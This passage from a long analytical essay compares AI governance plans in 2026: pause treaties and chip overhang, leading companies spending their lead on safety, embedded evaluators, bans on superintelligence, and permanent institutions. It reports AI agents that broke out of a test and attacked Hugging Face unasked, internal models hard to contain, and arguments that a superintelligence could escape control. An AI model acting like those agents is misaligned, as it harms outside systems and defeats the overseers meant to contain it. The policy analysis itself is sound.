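If an agreement collapses, the unused chips that built up during the pause may make the race resume at a faster pace than before. At Gan's rate of growth, compute would be 16 times larger after two years and about a thousand times larger after five. A government that had barely kept up with AI before the pause would then have much less time to react.

Plan A would deliberately build up an overhang, because it needs enormous data centres for safety research. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares this to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then study it from huge structures made of dry wood. If they lose control, the fire will spread much faster than it would have at first. Davidson admits the analogy is flawed, but asks how bad it would be to make the final leap in AI ten times faster.

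The overhang also includes software. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this gives anyone who cheats a list of banned methods they could use almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start a dangerously fast race, while only a few did when the pause began.

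Plan A would let each side destroy or seize the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. China would build its new ones in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that this might cause a crisis. A country can hide nuclear submarines and strike back after an attack, but it would lose exposed data centres in the first hours, so both sides would have reason to act first during a false alarm. A violation would also be much harder to confirm than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts might argue for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous.

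### A deadline, or fewer chips

Supporters of the delay view conclude that a pause needs a purpose and a deadline. Alexander wants the countries to get what they need from Plan A within a decade or two, before the politics fail or a hidden project succeeds. He also expects that training a dangerous AI will eventually take no more hardware than a university might own. After that, no country could trust an agreement, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

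Gan's game gives another reason for a deadline, because cheating isn't worthwhile if everyone will restart before the cheater can catch up. In the main example, the countries are willing to keep the agreement until month 18.9, when catching up would take 6.89 months, so a pause of about 26 months might hold to the end. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's payoffs don't include what a cheater would gain from a head start on the restart. A short deadline also helps only if researchers can finish their work by then.

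Other people conclude that governments should make the pause strong enough to last. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter proposed destroying a large share of the existing AI chips, the advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement broke down, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI, giving them time to negotiate again. The commenter trusted governments to control factories far more than to judge research papers. The stock market would crash, but the commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large anyway.

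A less drastic version, which one participant called "Plan A*", would keep much of Plan A but severely restrict the supply of chips instead of trying to stop progress in algorithms. The participant thought this could often buy 15 to 30 years by itself. Either version would deal with the main cause of decay in Gan's model. If neither country's compute grew, a country that cheated would need as long to catch up in the fifth year as in the first, unless better algorithms helped it.

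A member of the scenario's team replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better. But they said a secret cluster of 100,000 chips might then matter a great deal, though it would hardly matter under Plan A, especially if its owners spent ten years improving their algorithms while other countries argued about how to restart. The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project, that its chips would wear out after about five years, and that even a very capable AI would have trouble taking over a world without robots and big data centres.

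Restricting chips also removes much of the reason for the pause under Plan A, because researchers could not run a billion AIs on the alignment problem. The proposal therefore makes more sense to people who expect little from automated alignment research, or who think the world will be wiser in a few decades. To make the pause last, someone who expects AI to do most of that research would be giving up the main tool for ending it.

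## Buying time without a treaty: what companies can do alone

A company ahead of its rivals can slow down without anyone else's agreement. Suppose company A could build a dangerously capable model in January and company B couldn't until May. A can stop in January, spend up to four months on testing and alignment research, and still be the first to go further. Plan C depends on this strategy, which people in the field call "burning a lead".

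*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to hold AI development back from the abilities to judge how risky it is and to make it safe. Using up a lead only lets a company hold back. Company A also has to recognise in January that the danger has begun, and it needs something useful to do with the four months.

### A few weeks or half a year

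A's time runs out in May, because B can then build the same kind of model and take whatever risks it likes. The time gained therefore can't exceed the lead, which estimates in the 2026 debate put at between under a month and about six months. Scher and colleagues think the United States could also gain six months by pausing alone.

In Gan's main scenario, such a wait with the usual amount of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 56% if it lasted six months, or to 72% if it lasted one. If the company moved every chip to safety research, the chance would fall to about 28% after six months or 66% after one, but its customers would have no service in the meantime. These are rough estimates that rest on Gan's assumptions, and they leave out the danger from the existing model during the pause and from rivals who carry on as before.

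A company can use each month of its lead only once. If the dangerous period includes eight new models, a four-month lead allows a delay of about two weeks per model, and by the end its rival will have caught up.

Because followers progress largely by copying, as in Gan's simulation, a company that stopped and kept its results secret might get more time than its lead suggests. But a thief who copied its model files could wipe out the lead overnight.

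Copying also means that building a lead can speed up rivals. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If rivals follow closely, a company that races for two years to get a few months ahead may bring the dangerous models forward by more time than it can later delay them. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and the case for Plan C depends on it.

Companies can gain more time by stopping together than by stopping alone. If company A is one month ahead of B, and B is five months ahead of C, A can stop alone for one month before B catches up. If A and B both stop, they have about five months before C reaches B. But Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Stopping together, the most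 valuable kind of voluntary restraint, may therefore need government permission.

### Stop now, or save the lead for later

Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* on October 31, 2026. Under his definition of SURA (stop unilaterally and raise awareness), as quoted by Mowshowitz, companies that take alignment seriously would have to stop, and their employees would have to quit even if they work on alignment. A country that took the danger seriously would also have to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expected China to keep racing.

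Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that turn out well depend on Plan C. That plan needs people in the leading companies who care about alignment and are willing to use their lead time to work on it. If those people resign, or their companies drop out, the race continues with less careful people in front. He would therefore campaign for a global pause while preparing for the campaign to fail.

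This argument depends on how likely Plan C is to work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a global pause, that a pause would go well 90% of the time, and that without one Plan C would work half the time. If SURA lowers Plan C's chances from 50% to 40%, it has to raise the chance of a pause by 18 percentage points to break even. If Plan C has only a 10% chance to begin with, and SURA lowers that by the same proportion, to 8%, about 2 points are enough. People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless therefore have little to lose by giving it up. *AI 2040* has six authors, whose estimates of the risk under Plan C differ so widely that they could reasonably disagree about SURA even if they agreed on everything else.

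Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander for economic reasons. Monitoring a model closely during training and delaying whenever something looks risky both cost money, which a company can afford only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up, and everyone would then be competing too hard to be careful. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, using up a lead in 2026 would waste it, though a company that waited would have to keep its lead for three years.

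Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C might be needed and calls this Alexander's best point. He objects to treating SURA as a single package that the world either adopts or rejects. One engineer's resignation would change the chances of both plans only slightly, and Mowshowitz thinks resignations clearly help raise the alarm. He thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help even Plan C on balance, though he grants that extreme ones could do harm. He also puts the burden of proof on the people building something that might kill everyone.

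Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, one leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps all its capabilities research. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than defining one for the whole industry. It works with others to improve the definition later. Its staff move to alignment and products, so it still has something to sell. If no other company follows, it resumes training.

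A company could instead promise to pause once its rivals do. Irving replies that this promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies seldom do so. His own plan requires a similar judgement when the company decides whether enough others have followed, but by then it has at least given them a chance to. How much a company gives up by pausing depends on its lead. A company with a six-month lead could try a two-month pause and still be in front, but one with a three-week lead would probably lose first place.

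Vitalik Buterin, who would rather spread the means of defence widely than rely on one winner, objects to how much Plan C trusts the people carrying it out. He applies a test from Alexander's own older essays, which praised "asymmetric weapons" such as logical argument because they work better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for either side. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test, and he seems correct, since a reckless company that believes itself careful can follow the plan just as faithfully. The plan also works badly when several companies adopt it. If three companies each think they are the careful one, they will race for the lead, and the winner will have a smaller lead to use up.

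Alexander has answered part of this. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), a post hostile to his position, quotes his reply. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. So he does not prefer racing. But if both choices fail, the public has to rely on the winner's good intentions with no way to check them, which was the core of Buterin's complaint.

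### What companies and their staff promised

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so.

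Amodei's essay followed on September 12. Pacing, he wrote, does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Perez describes the plan as a combination of embedded evaluators and coordinated capability checkpoints. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, but an endorsement commits a company to very little. This is how the main proposals stood at the start of December 2026:

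| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's | **Committed** by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says that it has begun working with them |
| "Four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight | **Voluntary pact** between six companies and the White House |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies | **Proposed.** Parts of it need government support |
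| Coordination with China and other authoritarian states | **Proposed.** The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| A legal speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement | **Proposed** by Amodei in November as a principle for legislation |

The evaluators are the most solid result. Their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Without someone in that position, no rival could trust a company's claim to have slowed down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors represent an authority that can punish the bank. Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them, and the September plan doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

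In his second essay, Amodei takes a position far from SURA's, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. In the meantime he relies on a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others. Anthropic tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them. According to Amodei, once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in those practices.

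OpenAI's quick commitment to embedded evaluators suggests that this can work. However, accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and there is much less reason to expect rivals to copy the larger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that by trying to lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers the safety standard at the "top" woefully inadequate, and adds that Anthropic could still set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

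### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies' strongest internal models can ever be released safely. According to the report's more than two dozen sources, these models are far more capable than anything on sale and have been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models.

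Only the last of these clearly uses up a company's lead. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue, but usefully keeps the model away from criminals. If its researchers use the model to build the next one, though, the company may be moving faster than ever. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how far AI had advanced, and politicians would see less reason to act.

A model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced the attack to them four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. In its response to Mills, Anthropic also said that unreleased models can do harm, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company gave a date or a limit in its response.

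If the sources are right, Plan C is less likely to work, because it assumes that the leading company can safely contain a dangerous model while learning to align it. A company that can't contain the model during testing would have to stop earlier, with a weaker model. It might then have a smaller lead to use for alignment work, and less to learn from the model.

### Whether promises lead to laws

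Voluntary measures could prepare the way for public ones. Evaluators learn what to look for, companies get used to having them there, and a legislature can later make the arrangement compulsory. In September, Amodei asked governments to do this. His five principles for legislation, from November, cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time.

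Cynics suspect that the companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that their leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect. He adds that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't settle whether sincere people will keep a promise that hurts their company when a rival is only weeks behind.

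The money at stake makes it harder for companies to slow down alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

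The White House used voluntary promises as a substitute for regulation. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, and is President Trump's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", whereas the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. No federal law had followed by December, which fitted Sacks's reading better.

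So far, voluntary restraint has led to better inspection but no measurable delay. It might still provide a few useful weeks or months at a critical moment, if the leading company recognises the moment and can hold its model safely. A company can prepare for that while pressing for legislation, but the two conflict when a government accepts a company's promise of restraint in place of a law.

The government has already shown that it can make a company withdraw a model. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from that model and from a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone until it had blocked a known way around the safeguards. According to Perez, the department disclosed no specific security finding, and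 Anthropic disputed the danger. But the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. When Perez's article appeared in October, Congress had not created such a process, and state laws required companies to report and disclose risks but gave no one the power to halt a running system.

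## Never building superintelligence

A law could also forbid superintelligence altogether. Safety would then depend on the ban, and as long as it held, nobody would have to work out how to align a superintelligence. People would still have to make weaker AI behave, but they would probably survive their mistakes.

Proposals differ in how the ban could end. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support. Plan S has no planned end. Some people prefer it to Plan A for its simplicity, since nobody has to judge safety cases or hand power to AIs in 2040. Lawmakers can also ban systems with certain combinations of capabilities, whether or not anyone would call them superintelligent.

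At first, all of these would stop much the same projects. They would differ once a developer presented good evidence of safety, which regulators would have to consider under a conditional ban but could ignore under Plan S. If nobody can ever meet the condition, a conditional ban becomes permanent too.

### Aguirre's three traits

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a ban that combines traits with limits on compute. AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI about as capable as people. Aguirre reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence:

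- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can carry out tasks with many steps without much supervision, like a self-driving car.
- **Generality** is strong if it can do many things that nobody specifically trained it for, as GPT-4 could.
- **Intelligence** is strong if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does this in one narrow field.

He thinks people can manage a system with one of these traits, and with a lot of effort a system with two. A system with all three could replace people outright and might escape their control. The rules get stricter accordingly:

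| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Register with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
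| Above either compute limit | Banned until countries agree to lift the limit | Banned until countries agree to lift the limit |

So a developer could legally build an AGI below the compute limits if it could give the guarantees. Aguirre hopes that legal liability would stop most companies from trying. A developer would have to pay for any harm from such a system even if it had been careful, and grossly negligent executives could be personally liable. A company could avoid the stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. The threat of liability might deter a cautious board, but it would have less effect on one that expected AGI to make its company the richest in history. Aguirre accepts that liability ultimately can't replace regulation.

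The compute limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running the finished AI, which is very roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. No AI had exceeded the training limit when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, and the limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The training total includes the compute used for any larger AI that helped to teach the new one, so a company couldn't evade the limit by training a large model and then copying its abilities into a small one. The limit on running the AI exists because speed alone can make an AI impossible to supervise. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster.

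Aguirre proposes that the United States ask companies to stop larger training runs immediately, and warn other countries that it might resume them if they don't follow. Large clusters would later need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. He believes existing chips have the features needed for a first version of this system. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic and give hardware-enforced limits their lowest readiness grade.

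Better algorithms would weaken these limits too. If they kept improving threefold a year, an international agency would have to lower the training limit from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years to keep AI at the same level. Aguirre concedes that compute may eventually become a poor guide to danger. Regulators would then have to rely on the three traits, which are much harder to measure.

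Circumstances have also changed quickly since the proposal was made. In early 2025 Aguirre could say that existing systems lacked at least one of the three traits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were probably strong in all three, since they ran on general-purpose models and carried out a skilled attack that nobody had asked for. A rule that would have kept companies from building something new in 2025 might now make them withdraw products that people rely on, which is much harder to get through a legislature.

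Aguirre's ban is conditional. According to the campaign site Keep the Future Human, nobody should build these systems until people can guarantee that the systems are secure. He allows that humanity might one day choose to let machines run the world, if it does so after a global discussion and with a deep scientific understanding of AI.

### How much tools would have to supply

Aguirre calls the AI that would remain "Tool AI". It includes narrow systems like AlphaFold, passive "oracles" that answer questions, general assistants at about human level, and combinations of these that people can follow. He argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little". AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the limits wouldn't affect systems like it. Stopping short of AGI might also be better for workers. Aguirre cites economic models in which wages rise while AI automates parts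 of people's jobs, then collapse once it can do the whole job.

There are good reasons to doubt that tools could supply most of what people want from advanced AI. A biologist with excellent tools still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results, so the biologist limits how fast research can go. Much of the hope for superintelligence is that it would remove this limit, which requires combining the autonomy and generality that Aguirre wants to keep apart. He also admits that strengthening one trait tends to strengthen the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. A programmer can do this with a short loop that asks an oracle what to do next and carries out the answer.

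Tools would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find and pay a team of chemists willing to break the law, but a capable tool might make the team unnecessary. Aguirre is unsure whether society could manage such tools.

Bostrom found that building superintelligence was better than never building it at any risk of extinction below 97%, assuming people had 40 more years of life without it and 1,400 with it. If tools raised the 40 years to 80, the cut-off would fall only to 94%. Tools would have to give people 700 years to lower it to 50%. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions would therefore want a permanent ban only if they expected tools to extend life enormously or superintelligence to carry a very high risk of extinction. A ban is much easier to support if you doubt the 1,400 years or care about later generations.

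Aguirre calls the slower arrival of cures "a real cost", but says that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build AGI safely. This understates the harm of waiting. At today's rate of 60 million deaths a year, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year wait, and a permanent ban would deny everyone the benefits.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

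The case for a permanent ban would be far stronger if it were impossible to align or control a superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued at the greatest length that it is impossible, and he collected many of the arguments in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

One argument against ever building superintelligence is that people couldn't predict all of its decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be equally intelligent. Yampolskiy argues that people also couldn't fully understand such a system's reasons, or verify that it would stay safe as it learned and changed itself. Obedience wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that follows orders literally will carry out a badly worded one. If the AI instead does whatever it judges best for people, they no longer control the decision.

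Aguirre adds a principle from the study of control systems, Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs as many ways to respond as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't follow what the company was doing, let alone correct it.

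If control and alignment are impossible, the delay view fails. Research would never make a superintelligence safe to build, so a pause could only postpone the danger, and no honest regulator could approve a safety case. Governance would have to prevent superintelligence for as long as anyone could build it. Alignment research would still help with weaker systems, and might produce the evidence needed to persuade governments to keep the ban.

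The arguments don't establish that superintelligence can't be controlled. We can sometimes predict where a smarter agent will end up without predicting each step. A beginner can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves, for example, but can be almost certain that the grandmaster will win. A controller also only has to deal with whatever could push a system outside acceptable limits, not match everything the system can do, though with a superintelligence that might still be far too much.

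Control is also different from alignment. A proof that humans couldn't correct a superintelligence wouldn't show that they couldn't build one with goals that are good for people. Many people would object to living under such a system even if they didn't expect it to kill them.

Aguirre says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but adds in a footnote that the results are less thorough and less well checked than those of pure mathematics. He still hopes someone might use completely different methods to build an intelligence with provable safety properties. MIRI researchers Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". That expectation is enough to justify stopping now, but it leaves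 open whether better methods could one day work.

Aguirre also uses the fern to criticize AI companies' strategy of having each AI align its more powerful successor, and the objection would also apply to Plan A's chain of trust. Suppose the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only if its managers happen to care about ferns. This is a good warning against trusting a long chain just because each link looks sound. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a first-grader can only persuade a second-grader, while an AI might design its successor's goals and inspect the result.

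### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. The first criterion is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because an AI that only matched people across many tasks would qualify.

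The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity for automating or greatly accelerating AI research and for hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. An earlier announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also proposes banning the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a listed trait, and companies couldn't use one internally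 even if they withheld it from customers.

Separately, all development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. Companies would then submit plans before developing a system and need approval before releasing it. The department would watch for dangerous abilities and supervise both their removal and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

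The pause could therefore end once the department had written its rules, even if researchers had made no progress on alignment. The ban on superintelligence has no end condition, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. People who think current models are already too dangerous may welcome this. But it fits badly with the temporary pause, because when the pause ended, the department could legally approve hardly any leading models unless their developers had first removed every listed trait. Deception would be especially hard to remove, since even the best method in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' study didn't completely rid small models of it. Casar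 says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but it could cover quite modest systems if courts read the list literally.

Listing early signs, such as hacking or weapons knowledge, lets regulators test for them before anyone builds a superintelligence, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only when it was too late to enforce. The bill would be easier to apply if it set a limit for each ability or, as Aguirre does, required a combination of abilities.

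In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The bill would leave most existing uses of AI alone, but lawmakers would have to say when AI stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A strict definition might already cover that use of AI.

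The September bill had not become law by early December. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls, but American companies would have to stop first. A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. If no agreement followed in that time, a permanent American ban might mainly determine which other country built superintelligence.

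### A ban that fails and a ban that never ends

On the day the bill came out, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with several co-authors, proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, with licences for AI above certain levels of compute and a ban on AI that improves itself. Aguirre endorses that proposal too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan, because all frontier development would go through a single international body.

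According to Aguirre, another reason to act before a dangerous system exists is that a company that has spent a fortune building one will want to use it, and other people will want to steal it. Banning the project early avoids both problems, but it means acting on weaker evidence.

Keeping the ban in force would be harder. Aguirre points out that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he adds that they chose not to, and that attempts to stop a major power from developing something it badly wants have a poor record. Even a ban with only a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have just a 37% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%. If Yampolskiy is right, a single collapse could be fatal, however long the ban had worked before.

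Others worry that a ban would last too long. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a writer on LessWrong, argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which investors lose interest. The writer argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing, which comes slowly, and on huge investment, which depends on momentum that would be difficult to regain. The writer cites the market's nervousness during the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as a sign of how easily this could happen. Wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

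Grace had taken nearly the opposite position three weeks earlier. She compares people who fear stopping for ever to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they never find another way to get warm. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people will remember that they want it. She also finds it strange to distrust future generations so much that the present one should take an enormous risk to keep them from making the decision.

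Grace is more convincing on whether a stop would last forever. Investors could lose interest for years, but wolajacy's own argument still allows computing to get cheaper. Aguirre cites a historical fall of about 30% a year in the cost of a given level of performance. If that continued, a $10 billion project would cost about $100 million after 13 years, and many more companies and governments could afford it. The fall might slow without the AI boom to fund better chips, and a strict law could hold back even a cheap project. Still, a stop seems more likely to delay superintelligence by decades than to prevent it forever, though people who are old or ill now would still lose their chance to benefit from it.

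The two objections also weaken each other. If bans on AI usually collapse, humanity is unlikely to lose superintelligence's benefits for ever. A ban that did last for ever would provide the protection its supporters want. The worst outcome would be a ban that lasted 40 years and then collapsed before anyone had learned to align a superintelligence. People would have gone without the benefits all that time and would then face the original danger, probably with much cheaper chips. Even supporters of a permanent ban therefore have a reason to keep alignment research going, unless they are sure it can never succeed.

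## Permanent institutions as the main protection

A ban on very powerful AI protects people only until somebody builds it. Many supporters of the institutions view expect that to happen, and they want to know what would protect people afterwards. Stephen Casper gave one of the bluntest answers in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, published in March 2025. Casper has worked on technical alignment himself, but he thinks AI safety researchers put far too much faith in it.

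### Casper's argument

If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one small coalition will control the technology everywhere or the technology will spread. Casper thinks it will spread, because powerful technologies nearly always have, and because existing power structures are hard to overthrow. Nuclear weapons might have given one country a kind of global control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it.

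Once powerful AI has spread, some of the people who have it will be reckless or malicious. Alignment would then be enough only if everyone in control of such a system were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe could come from changes in society as a whole, as it might if people gradually lost all influence because nobody needed their work. Casper considers both conditions highly uncertain.

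Casper's best example is nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved its "alignment" problem, since power stations reliably make electricity and warheads reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time.

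Progress on alignment could make things worse by bringing powerful AI sooner and giving criminals a more obedient tool. Casper concludes that safety is an endless "unsexy struggle". He wants the AI safety community to focus mainly on strengthening government agencies, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters.

The premise that AI will spread is plausible but not certain. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, but AI, unlike atomic bombs, helps people build better versions of it, so a leader in AI might pull away as no nuclear power could. For now, though, the estimated leads of a few weeks to six months fit Casper's forecast better. He also says that AI companies benefit when people fear the machines instead of the companies. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of how hard alignment is.

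### Whether the danger has to end

In an essay from late 2022, Casper had argued that the acute period of danger must end at some point. For that to happen, he wrote, whatever institutions control powerful AI would have to mean well, remain stable, align their systems, survive disasters, and keep out anyone who would misuse the technology. He was already doubtful, noting that the longest continuous government he could name, the Republic of Venice, lasted 1,100 years and changed a great deal in that time.

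By 2025 he had largely given up on keeping bad actors out, because he expected the technology to spread and found the alternative alarming. If the old list of requirements and the new forecast are both right, the danger never ends.

Permanent institutions could keep the total risk of catastrophe low, but only if they kept reducing the annual risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk is 0.5%. If it stays there, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 39%, and over enough centuries a catastrophe is almost certain. If institutions halve the annual risk every ten years, the total chance stays below 10% indefinitely.

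A commenter on the 2022 essay doubted that this problem was specific to AI. The commenter argued that if new technologies keep making irreversible destruction easier, the world will need a general way to govern them, and measures against any one technology only postpone that need. Solving alignment would give humanity an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and politics could change a lot in the meantime. Alignment would then buy time for governance, the reverse of the delay view. Casper answered that many useful measures, such as auditing models and influencing the supply of chips, are still specific to AI.

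### Byrnes: institutions need something to enforce

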